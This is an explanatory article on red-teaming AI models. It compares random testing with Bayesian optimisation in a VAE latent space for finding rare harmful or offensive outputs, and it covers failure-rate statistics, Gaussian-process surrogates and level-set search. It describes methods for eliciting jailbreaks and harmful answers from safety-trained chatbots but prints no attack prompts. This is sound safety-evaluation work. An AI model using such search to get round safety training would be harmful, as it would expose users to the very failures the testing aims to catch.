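# Searching for rare model failures by Bayesian optimisation in a learned latent space, compared with random red-teaming

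## Why does random testing miss rare failures?

Latent-space Bayesian optimisation searches for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. It combines two older tools, autoencoders and Bayesian optimisation. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses inputs such as sentences or images into short lists of numbers and can turn such lists back into inputs. Bayesian optimisation is a statistical procedure that uses the results so far to choose what to try next. In principle, the combination should find a model's rare failures in far fewer trials than random testing. Trials take time and money, and a model that behaves well in thousands of them can still do harm once millions of people use it.

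Random testing is the baseline for any cleverer search. It is simple, easy to set up and works well for common failures. A few lines of arithmetic explain why it misses rare ones, and the result depends on exactly what counts as a failure.

### What counts as a failure

A tester sends an input to the *target model*, the language or image model under test, and a *judge* (a classifier, another model or a person) scores the output for how harmful or wrong it is. Each round is one *query*, and the *query budget* is the number of queries the tester can run. An input is a *failure* if its output scores above a threshold the tester fixed beforehand. The *failure rate* is the share of tested inputs that are failures.

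Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, put the same thing in symbols. Take a distribution D of possible inputs x, a model M, and a yes-or-no property C that equals 1 when the output is bad. The number to know is then

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes at random from D.

This p is the *base rate*, the failure rate that purely random testing would settle on in the long run.

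*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments whose targets included the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. A classifier rated the offensiveness of each reply from −1 to 1, with 0 as the threshold for a failure. When test messages were picked at random from a million written by the language model Bloom, 0.8% of them led to an offensive reply, or about 160 failures in the full budget of 20,000 queries. With the same chatbot and classifier, the rate was 25.2% when the messages came from 63,000 lines of Bot Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

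A model's failure rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that the rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling scheme. A tester can therefore shift the rate without changing the model, by changing any of the other four. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the measured failure rate, p. An inaccurate judge fills the list of failures with false alarms, a risk that Lee and colleagues acknowledge for their own classifiers.

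Random testing can also miss a failure because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an input that passes once may fail when it is run again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most probable wording. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

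### Where the tests come from

*Red-teaming* means deliberately searching for inputs on which a model fails, ideally before anyone else finds them. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Testers usually get their inputs in one of three ways.

Testers can draw tests at random from a pool, such as a log of past conversations or a public dataset. They can ask people to try to break the model; people bring imagination and knowledge of the world, but they are slow and expensive. Or they can have a language model write the tests, which is how the field gets very large numbers of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) prompted a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful to write questions aimed at extracting instructions for dangerous substances, and sampled 100,000 questions from each prompt.

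These sources overlap. For example, a language model wrote the Bloom pool and people supplied the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool, but Lee and colleagues sampled at random from both. *Random red-teaming* here means any testing in which earlier results don't influence the choice of the next input. This includes sending a model 100,000 machine-written questions, however clever they are. It excludes testing by a person who notices that the model struggled with one question and presses harder on the next.

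### The arithmetic of random draws

Suppose each random query has probability p of being a failure. It passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 queries, a tester who tries 20,000 random queries has only about an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure.

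When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np), so only the product np matters, which is the expected number of failures. In the example, np is 0.2. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, np has to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 300,000 queries (Kaur gives the exact figure as 299,572), or fifteen times the budget.

| Failure rate | Failures expected in 20,000 queries | Chance of at least one | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
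|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | almost 100% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | almost 100% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% | about 3,000,000 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100, in the top rows of the table, a few hundred random queries will almost certainly find a failure, so showing that the problem exists doesn't require a more sophisticated search. The Bloom pool's failure rate of 0.8% is close to this, so good results on that pool are little evidence that a method would work at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

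The same calculation also gives an upper bound on p when every query passes. Suppose 20,000 random queries have all passed. If p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n queries would be less than 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 20,000 queries the bound is 1.5 in 10,000, which is fifteen times the rate in the example. The result is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or zero. Wu and Hilton point out that once p falls well below 1/n, the observed failure rate is almost always 0, so the tester can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

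Kaur measures how little a clean run, one with no failures, should change anyone's beliefs about the failure rate. The method compares how likely a clean run is under two hypotheses, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. If p is 1 in 100,000, a clean run of 20,000 queries is 82% likely under the higher rate and 90% likely under the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible beforehand should still think them almost equally plausible.

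These calculations assume that the queries are independent, but those in real test sets often aren't. People and language models tend to write prompts in families, by paraphrasing one template many times, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 20,000 queries are then equivalent to about 5,900 independent ones, and the bound on p rises to roughly 5 in 10,000. Kaur calls this step a heuristic, but positive correlation within families does raise the bound.

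p is also an average over queries, so it hides differences between them. Jones and colleagues give each query its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. For a given list of n queries, the chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and they find that the few queries with the largest probabilities often account for much of the risk. For example, if 999 prompts in a pool of 1,000 never cause a failure and one does 1% of the time, the average is 1 in 100,000. Random draws would then need about 100,000 queries, on average, to hit a failure, while someone who already knew the bad prompt would need about 100.

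Random testing can't exploit this because it doesn't use earlier results to choose later queries. The last of 20,000 queries comes from the same distribution as the first, however the judge rated the ones in between. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars met this problem earlier. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes random search as inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare. The usual remedy is a score that registers near misses. In a collision test, the score can be the closest distance between two aircraft, so a simulated flight in which they nearly touch helps show where to search next, even though it counts as a pass. A judge that returns a graded score might provide similar guidance for a language model. The case for guided search depends on whether that guidance is useful,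 which has to be tested empirically.

### Why one in 100,000 is a lot

Even rare failures can happen often when a model is widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The latest figure for prompts, 2.5 billion a day, dates from July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 25,000 failures a day, and the upper bound that 20,000 clean queries allow would produce 375,000. Even a rate of one in a billion, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) places out of reach of plain random sampling, would produce two or three a day.

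Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions daily. Random testing can therefore miss failures that occur in deployment. How much this matters depends on how severe the failure is. A model that replies rudely 25,000 times a day is an embarrassment, but giving out working instructions for a weapon even once is a disaster.

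That multiplication relies on the big assumption that real prompts fail at the same rate as test prompts. A test that finds no failures on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate under another. Real traffic may well be milder than a set of adversarial prompts, in which case the result overstates the problem, but it may also be worse. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs which are very rare in training can become common when circumstances change, especially when someone changes them on purpose. A *jailbreak*, a prompt built to get round a model's safety training, might essentially never appear in a random sample, then appear constantly once somebody posts it online.

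Random testing works best when developers can sample from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used uniform samples of past conversations to forecast how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, the forecasts were more accurate than estimates from sets of deliberately difficult prompts. This is a good reason to use random sampling to measure failures that are common enough to appear in the sample.

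### Three different goals

"Finding rare failures" can mean at least three things, and a method can be good at one and poor at another.

The least ambitious goal of testing is to find a single failure. Safety engineers call this *falsification*, because one counterexample refutes the claim that the system never fails. If a random query causes a failure with probability p, random testing needs 1/p queries on average to find one. A guided search could need fewer, because it can follow rising scores towards the nearest failure and stop there.

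Red-teamers usually want to find many kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues define the task as finding as many *diverse* failures as possible within the budget, since a thousand rewordings of one offensive exchange reveal only one problem. Random testing finds each kind of failure in proportion to how common it is. Suppose 1 in 100 queries in a pool causes a failure, and 1 in 1,000 of those failures is of a more severe kind. A random test of 20,000 queries will produce around 200 failures, but has an 82% chance of finding none of the severe kind. Guided search can also miss kinds of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

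Estimating how often failures occur is a separate task, and the one that matters most for a decision to release. The failure rate observed in random testing is right on average, with a relative error of about 1/√(np) for n queries and a true failure rate p. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 observed failures, which means ten million queries if the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. To get reference values for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, Wu and Hilton ran their models on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, which was feasible only because the models were tiny. Other statistical methods can estimate such probabilities with less computation, but they have problems of their own.

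Corso and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into falsification, finding the *most likely* failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Red-teamers would replace the second task with finding a variety of failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) adopts Corso and colleagues' list and argues that estimating the probability well also accomplishes the other two tasks, because mapping where failures lie turns up examples and shows which is most likely.

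If 40% of the queries in a guided search produce failures, users may still meet such failures far less often, because the search concentrates on particular regions. If a guided search finds no failures, the rule of three can't be used to bound the failure rate, because the queries depend on one another. Kaur therefore counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it ran to 20,000 queries.

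## How does Bayesian optimisation in a learned latent space work?

A guided search chooses its next query by predicting which untested inputs will behave like the ones that scored high. This is difficult with text, which has no ready measure of similarity. Two prompts that differ by one word can have opposite meanings, and there is no defined midpoint between two sentences. Latent-space Bayesian optimisation therefore searches over vectors of numbers, where distance and direction are clearly defined.

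### The loop

The vectors, called *latent codes*, come from an autoencoder and hold perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred numbers each. The autoencoder's *encoder* produces them, its *decoder* turns them back into inputs, and the *latent space* is the space of all possible codes. A tester who follows the full method works through these steps:

1. Collect many inputs of the relevant kind, such as prompts or photographs, and train the autoencoder on them. They need no scores.
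2. Pick some starting codes, either by encoding real inputs or by sampling codes at random and decoding them. Send the inputs to the target model and have the judge score the outputs.
3. Fit a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of any code from the scores so far.
4. Find the code with the highest value of an *acquisition function*, a formula that uses the surrogate's predictions to rate how useful each possible query would be.
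5. Decode that code, send the resulting input to the target model and score the output.
6. Add the code and its score to the data, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

*Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (Moss, Ober and Diethe, 2025) describes the same loop but adds a limit on the search. Codes can take any value, so the tester usually searches only within a box, from −δ to δ in every dimension. A box that is too small may leave out the best codes, but a larger one takes more queries to explore.

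Only steps 2 and 5 use queries. The other steps use extra computation to reduce the number of queries needed. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) recommends Bayesian optimisation for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, typically with a limit of a few hundred evaluations. A chatbot answers in seconds, so saving queries is less useful unless judging the answers is slow or expensive, as it is when people judge them.

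### Training the autoencoder

The usual choice is a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder doesn't assign an input x to a single code. It gives a normal distribution over codes, written q(z | x), with a mean m and a standard deviation s in each dimension. The decoder gives a distribution p(x | z) over the inputs that a code z could stand for. Training adjusts both networks to maximise, over all the training inputs,

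L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the average E runs over codes z drawn from q(z | x).

The term E[log p(x | z)] rewards accurate reconstruction, meaning that the decoder gives a high probability to the sentence that was encoded. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it penalises the encoder for straying from p(z), a fixed *prior* distribution that is normally a standard bell curve centred on zero. In each dimension the penalty is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, and about 3.8 when m = 2 and s = 0.1. Training therefore favours placing an input far from the centre, or giving it a narrow distribution, only if this improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the penalty. L(x) is a lower bound on the log-probability that the whole model assigns to x, so raising it also makes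 the VAE a better model of the data.

The penalty matters because the search will try codes that no training input produced. A plain autoencoder doesn't constrain how its codes are spread out, so it can leave "dead areas" between them that decode to nonsense. The phrase comes from *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues, 2016), which used a VAE to reduce the problem. A VAE's encoder adds noise to each input's code, so the decoder has to learn to handle nearby codes too. Some dead areas remain even so. About a quarter of 5,000 random codes from the paper's main VAE yielded no valid molecule in 1,000 decoding attempts.

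The method is practical because the VAE trains on unscored inputs, so it can learn from hundreds of thousands of examples without querying the target model. This training requires a large collection of such inputs, as González-Duque, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey and benchmark of high-dimensional Bayesian optimization of discrete sequences*. That requirement is rarely an obstacle for chatbot prompts and ordinary photographs.

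### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

The surrogate is nearly always a *Gaussian process* (GP). For each code z, a GP predicts a normal distribution of possible scores, where the mean μ(z) is the predicted score and the standard deviation σ(z) is the uncertainty in that prediction. The uncertainty lets the search distinguish a code that probably scores low from one whose score is still largely unknown, which a predicted score alone would not.

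A *kernel* k(z, z′) fixes how strongly the GP expects the scores of two codes to be correlated. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the codes and ℓ is the *length scale*. With ℓ = 1, codes at a distance of 1 have a correlation of 0.61. At a distance of 2 it is 0.14, and at 3 only 0.01. A score is therefore informative about its near neighbours and says almost nothing about codes more than three length scales away.

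Suppose the tester has scored n codes. Let **y** be the list of their scores, K the n × n table of kernel values between them, and **k** the list of kernel values between them and an untested code z. If the GP expects a score of zero with a variance of 1 before seeing any data, then Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, give its predictions as

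μ(z) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**y**

σ²(z) = 1 − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**.

The predicted score is a weighted sum of the observed scores, in which nearby codes tend to count for more. The factor K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so that two almost identical prompts don't count as separate evidence. The variance, which measures the GP's uncertainty, starts at 1 and falls as the tester scores codes close to z. It depends on which codes the tester has scored but not on the scores **y**, which don't appear in its formula.

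These formulas assume that a code always gets the same score, which isn't true if the language model samples its words at random. The standard remedy is to add a noise variance to the diagonal entries of K. The GP then treats each score as a noisy measurement instead of fitting it exactly.

Testers also have to choose the length scale, and they usually pick the value that makes the scores so far most probable. If it is too long, the GP smooths over a narrow pocket of failures, and if it is too short, the scores of neighbouring codes have no effect on the GP's predictions.

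GPs can also struggle with many queries or many dimensions. Exact calculation takes time proportional to n³, and for a budget of 20,000 queries, like that of Lee and colleagues, the table K alone has 400 million entries. Frazier says that most successful uses of Bayesian optimisation have had 20 dimensions or fewer, whereas the latent spaces of Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues had 156 and 196. González-Duque and colleagues cite recent work that disputes the traditional limit and attributes much of the trouble to poorly chosen settings. Even so, scores can be harder to predict from latent codes than from the inputs, and researchers have proposed many fixes.

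### Choosing the next query

The code with the highest predicted score isn't always the best one to try. A search that always picks it will settle on the first good region it finds, and one that always picks the most uncertain code will wander without using what it has learned. Acquisition functions strike a balance between the two. Write f⁺ for the best score so far, Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve, and u = (μ(z) − f⁺)/σ(z). The three best-known rules are then:

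- Probability of improvement: PI(z) = Φ(u)
- Expected improvement: EI(z) = (μ(z) − f⁺)Φ(u) + σ(z)φ(u)
- Upper confidence bound: UCB(z) = μ(z) + κσ(z)

PI is the chance that z beats the best score so far, by however little. EI also accounts for the size of the gain. It is the average of max(0, f(z) − f⁺) over the GP's predicted distribution of scores at z. UCB is an optimistic estimate of the score, and the tester can raise κ to explore more.

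All three formulas take little compute, so a computer can compare thousands of codes without querying the target model. EI, the most widely used, scores each query as if it were the last, so it ignores how much the result would help later queries. In a long search, a miss may be worth more than a success if it reveals more about where to search next.

### A worked example

In this example, the latent space has one dimension, and the GP has the settings above and a length scale of 1. The tester has scored two codes, z = −1 at 0.1 and z = 1 at 0.6, so f⁺ = 0.6. The tester must now choose whether to query z = 0, between the two codes, or z = 2, beyond the higher-scoring one.

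The two tested codes are 2 apart, so the kernel value between them is e^(−2) ≈ 0.135. K therefore has ones on its diagonal and 0.135 elsewhere, and K⁻¹**y** is (0.019, 0.597).

At z = 2, the distances to the tested codes are 3 and 1, so **k** = (0.011, 0.607), and

μ(2) = 0.011 × 0.019 + 0.607 × 0.597 ≈ 0.363

σ(2) = √(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.792

u = (0.363 − 0.6)/0.792 ≈ −0.300

EI(2) = −0.237 × 0.382 + 0.792 × 0.381 ≈ 0.21.

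At z = 0, both distances are 1, so **k** = (0.607, 0.607), and

μ(0) = 0.607 × (0.019 + 0.597) ≈ 0.374

σ(0) = √(1 − 0.648) ≈ 0.593

u = (0.374 − 0.6)/0.593 ≈ −0.381

EI(0) = −0.226 × 0.352 + 0.593 × 0.371 ≈ 0.14.

The predicted scores at z = 0 and z = 2 are almost the same, but z = 0 has a tested code on each side, while z = 2 has one on only one side. The GP's prediction is therefore less certain at z = 2, and the true score there could be further above it, so the search tries z = 2. The table also includes three more codes and the other two rules, with κ = 1.

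| Code z | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty σ | EI | PI | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.003 | 0.991 | 0.166 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.018 | 0.792 | 0.107 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.374 | 0.593 | 0.141 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.792 | 0.211 | 0.38 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.991 | 0.189 | 0.30 | 1.07 |

All three rules pick z = 2 from this list. If the search can choose any point on the line, EI peaks at 0.215 near z = 2.2, while PI peaks at about 0.50 right beside z = 1. The GP predicts a score of around 0.6 there with almost no uncertainty, and PI counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. In red-teaming, PI would therefore use its queries on rewordings of a prompt that already works. The usual fix is to require an improvement of at least some margin ξ, but Brochu and colleagues cite a warning that results are very sensitive to its size. The search stays local if the margin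 is too small and is slow to follow up good leads if it is too large.

The search chooses its next code based on the score at z = 2. If the score is 0.9, the GP raises its prediction for z = 3 from 0.08 to 0.53, and the search tries z = 3 next because it has the highest EI of the remaining codes in the table, at 0.145. If the score is only 0.2, EI at z = 3 drops to 0.076, and the search moves to z = −3, at the other end of the line, where EI is still 0.166 because the GP's prediction there is very uncertain.

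### From molecules to failures

The method comes from chemistry. Chemists have made only about 10^8 substances out of perhaps 10^23 to 10^60 drug-like molecules, and Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues wanted a better way to search the rest for drugs. They trained a VAE on 250,000 commercially available molecules, each written as a string of characters. They then trained a GP to predict a molecule's quality from its latent code, with quality defined as five times a drug-likeness score minus a score for how hard the molecule is to make. Starting from molecules in the bottom tenth, 200 steps of GP-guided search consistently reached better molecules than 400 steps of random search. The GP-guided search also beat a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidates by mutating and recombining old ones. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* describes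 latent-space search as particularly popular for molecule design, usually with a VAE and a GP.

Two details of that experiment make it less encouraging for red-teamers. First, the GP had already learned from 2,000 scored molecules, which don't count among its 200 steps. A formula can score a molecule with almost no computation, but scoring 2,000 prompts would take 2,000 queries. Second, the VAE learned to predict chemical properties while it learned to reconstruct molecules, which arranged the latent space so that good molecules lay on one side and bad ones on the other. When the researchers left out the property prediction, they could see no such pattern. The equivalent for red-teaming would be to train the VAE to predict failure scores, which a tester can get only by querying the model.

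To hunt for failures, the tester replaces molecular quality with a chain of three steps,

f(z) = J(M(g(z))),

where g decodes the code into an input, M is the target model and J is the judge. Every link can add noise, including the decoder, which may turn the same code into slightly different sentences. A molecule's drug-likeness, by contrast, comes out the same every time.

The score may also lack continuity, which Frazier lists among the usual requirements of Bayesian optimisation. Continuity here means that a small step in z makes a small difference to the score. A well-trained chatbot may refuse nearly everything in a region but comply with one particular wording. The other scores in that region are then flat and near zero, so they don't help the GP locate the failure.

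Bad decoding is also a bigger problem for prompts than for molecules. Chemistry software can detect an invalid molecule and discard it before anyone scores it. A chatbot will still answer a garbled prompt, which uses up a query, and any failure it causes may be one no user would ever encounter. A tester can filter out garbled prompts before sending them, but may also discard strange-looking prompts that attackers would use.

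Finally, a VAE can only decode the kind of data it was trained on. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained a second VAE on very small molecules. It reconstructed 99.4% of the small molecules in a test set but only 1.4% of a sample of larger, drug-like molecules. A VAE trained on everyday prompts may do as badly with jailbreaks written in code or invented alphabets.

### The highest score or every failure?

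Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest score, but a red-teamer usually wants to find every input that scores above a threshold. If any score of 0.5 or more counts as a failure, finding a third failure is much more useful than learning that the first two score 0.8 and 0.9. Once a query reaches the top of the judge's scale, no later query can score higher, so expected improvement is no longer a useful guide for the search, however many failures remain.

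The alternative is *level-set estimation*. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines the task as using as few queries as possible to sort all points into a *superlevel set*, where f(x) > h for a chosen threshold h, and a *sublevel set*, where f(x) < h. In engineering, the region above a threshold is often the set of conditions under which a system fails (*An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, 2025).

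The surrogate can be the same GP, but the rule for choosing queries changes. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) introduced LSE, an algorithm that computes a confidence interval for each prediction. If the whole interval lies above or below the threshold, LSE classifies the point accordingly. It leaves the other points unclassified and chooses the next query from them.

Suppose the threshold in the worked example is 0.5 and the intervals extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction. After the queries at −1 and 1, the GP can classify only the codes within about 0.05 of z = 1 as failures. It predicts a score of exactly 0.5 near z = 0.4 and z = 1.6, so a rule that tests the most ambiguous code would query one of these to find out how far the region of failures extends. Expected improvement instead queries z = 2.2, because the score there might be higher.

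*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* warns that testing the most ambiguous point can leave the search stuck at a point whose true score is almost exactly h, because that point stays ambiguous however precisely the GP estimates its score. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) instead chooses the query expected to most enlarge the region known to lie above the threshold. This is closer to what a red-teamer wants, since it favours finding new failures over locating the border precisely. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also treats the search for a model's failures as a superlevel-set problem.

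Maximisation and level-set estimation are closely related. *Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, handles both with one algorithm that reduces the GP's uncertainty about a set of points. For maximisation, the set contains every point that could still be the maximum, and for level-set estimation it contains every point that is still unclassified. As a rough guide, maximisation suits a tester who needs only one counterexample, while level-set estimation suits one who wants to know how far the failures spread.

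### Four variants

Much of the evidence on guided search for failures comes from methods that use a surrogate and an acquisition function but no VAE. These methods differ mainly in how they turn the surrogate's selection into an actual input.

| Variant | What the surrogate works on | How the next input arises | Can it test new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding from a VAE | Latent codes | The decoder produces it from the chosen code | Yes, if they resemble the VAE's training data |
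| Pool-based search | Embeddings of a fixed list of inputs | The tester takes it from the list | No |
| Named attributes | Settings such as topic, tone or lighting | A template, a simulator or a language model produces it to order | Yes, within the attributes named |
| Steering a language model | Embeddings of earlier inputs | A language model writes it after seeing chosen examples | Yes |

Pool-based search uses an *embedding*, a vector that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. Embedding models are easy to obtain, but they generally have no decoder, so the search can only choose from a list of inputs prepared in advance. Lee and colleagues choose test messages for chatbots in this way. Every candidate is a readable input, and finding the best acquisition value only requires calculating it for each item. However, the search can find only the failures already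 on the list, which number about 8,000 in their Bloom pool.

A surrogate over named attributes takes a few human-readable settings as input. A tester might describe each prompt by its language, topic and politeness, and use the surrogate to choose the next combination. The small number of dimensions suits a GP, and the results are easy to interpret. They might show, for instance, that the model fails on medical questions in Portuguese. But the search varies only the attributes that somebody thought to name. Huang and colleagues use a simpler, related method in one version of *ProEval*. They choose among topics with a *bandit* rule, which scores each topic by its failure rate so far, plus a bonus if the topic has had few tests.

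The remaining variant uses a language model in place of the decoder. *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization* (Agarwal, Arivazhagan et al., 2025) describes one such method, called BOPRO. A language model first writes a batch of candidate solutions. An embedding model turns them into vectors, and BOPRO uses a GP fitted to their scores to choose a new vector that looks promising. BOPRO has no decoder to turn this vector into text, so it finds the earlier candidates with the most similar embeddings and shows them to the language model as examples. The model then writes similar new candidates, which BOPRO scores and adds to the GP's data.

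OPRO, the main competing method, always shows the model the highest-scoring candidates. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate how BOPRO differs with a word-guessing game in which the hidden word is "wordsmith". OPRO would show the best guesses so far, "word" and "sentence". BOPRO might show "lock" and "metal", which scored lower, and the model might then guess "locksmith", from which it could easily reach "wordsmith".

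BOPRO was tested on three tasks, none of which involved red-teaming. In the word game, each guess was scored on its similarity to the hidden word. Within 1,000 guesses, BOPRO solved more of the 50 puzzles than any rival, by at least 10 percentage points. Repeated sampling from a fixed prompt, the closest equivalent to random red-teaming, failed on most of them. With a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8B, BOPRO solved 67% to 77% of the puzzles, depending on the acquisition function, and repeated sampling solved 14%.

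In the second task, designing drug molecules for 58 proteins, BOPRO was only slightly better than OPRO on average. OPRO proposed longer molecules and more invalid ones, which slowed it so much that it finished only 12 proteins when given the same two days as BOPRO.

On the third task, writing short programs to solve 130 pattern puzzles, BOPRO did worse than OPRO and even repeated sampling. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether it had explored too little and found that it hadn't. On puzzles where the early attempts scored badly, one version of BOPRO did about as well as repeated sampling, and both beat OPRO. The embedding was a more likely cause. Two programs that differ by a single inequality sign can behave completely differently, but the embedding model placed them close together, so the GP predicted similar scores for them.

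The word game was unusually easy for this kind of search because its scores were similarities between embeddings, so words with similar embeddings had to get similar scores. In red-teaming a chatbot, prompts with similar embeddings won't necessarily get similar scores. If changing one word in a prompt turns a refusal into a harmful answer but barely changes the embedding, red-teaming will be more like the program puzzles.

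## How well does the search work inside a latent space?

A VAE's latent space can have the same fault as the embedding that probably hurt BOPRO's performance on the program puzzles, and encoding an input and decoding it again adds further errors. Most of the evidence on how much these problems matter comes from chemistry, where researchers have measured them and tried several fixes.

### Why the predictions can be poor

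A GP relies on nearby codes having similar scores, but a VAE is trained without the scores, so its codes may not be arranged that way. Moss and colleagues explain that the VAE's neural network can distort which molecules are near each other, so a score that changes smoothly between similar molecules may change abruptly in the latent space. Researchers call this poor *alignment*. A VAE for chatbot prompts might group them by topic and length, because these help it reproduce the wording, and scatter the prompts that cause failures.

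The decoder's randomness makes prediction even harder. Suppose a code decodes 30% of the time to a prompt that scores 1, and otherwise to prompts that score 0. Its average score is 0.3, but every query returns 0 or 1. A tester would need about 21 queries of that code to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1. A standard GP can only treat the variation as noise or overfit to it, and Moss and colleagues point out that this makes its predictions less useful across the rest of the space.

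Encoding can also attach a score to the wrong code. Suppose a tester encodes a known jailbreak that scored 0.9, but the code decodes to a blander paraphrase that would score 0.1. The tester then fits the GP to a score of 0.9 at that code, although querying it would return 0.1. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Bayesian Optimization via Autoregressive Normalizing Flows*, call this the *value discrepancy problem*. *Advancing Bayesian Optimization via Learning Correlated Latent Space* (2023) describes the gap as inherent to the method, because the GP works on codes while the scores come from inputs.

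The discrepancy arises when a tester encodes real inputs to start the search, or retrains the VAE midway, after which old codes may decode to something different. It doesn't arise when the search picks a code, decodes it and scores the result, because the score then belongs to what the code produced. Starting from random codes avoids the need to encode real inputs, but loses the advantage of starting from known failures.

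Chu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion-based Latent Bayesian Optimization*, measured this effect by fitting a GP to 300 scored molecules and predicting the scores of 100 others. The GP failed to fit even the 300 training molecules when it used the encoder's codes, but its predictions were accurate when it used codes that decoded exactly to the right molecules. The molecules and scores were the same both times, so only the codes can explain the difference.

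### Retraining the VAE on high scorers

Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, start from another problem, that a VAE gives little room to high-scoring inputs. A VAE decodes reliably only from the region of latent space that is likely under its prior, and training fills that region with inputs roughly in proportion to how common they are in the training data. If 1 in 100,000 training prompts causes a failure, those prompts get about 1/100,000 of the region. High-scoring inputs unlike anything in the training data may get no room at all, in which case even a perfect search with an unlimited budget couldn't find them.

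Their remedy, *weighted retraining*, is to retrain the VAE periodically during the search, on the old data plus the new queries, and to give high scorers more weight. Among N inputs, an input x gets a weight of

w(x) ∝ 1 / (kN + rank(x)),

where rank(x) is the number of inputs that score higher than x. A small k concentrates the weight on the best inputs, and a very large k makes all the weights equal.

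With 10,000 inputs that all have different scores and k = 0.001, the top 1% of inputs get 35% of the weight. A new input that scores higher than all the others gets 1.4%, compared with 0.01% under equal weighting. A few high-scoring new inputs can therefore substantially change a VAE that has learned from thousands of old ones. If the new inputs score badly, they get little weight and the VAE hardly changes.

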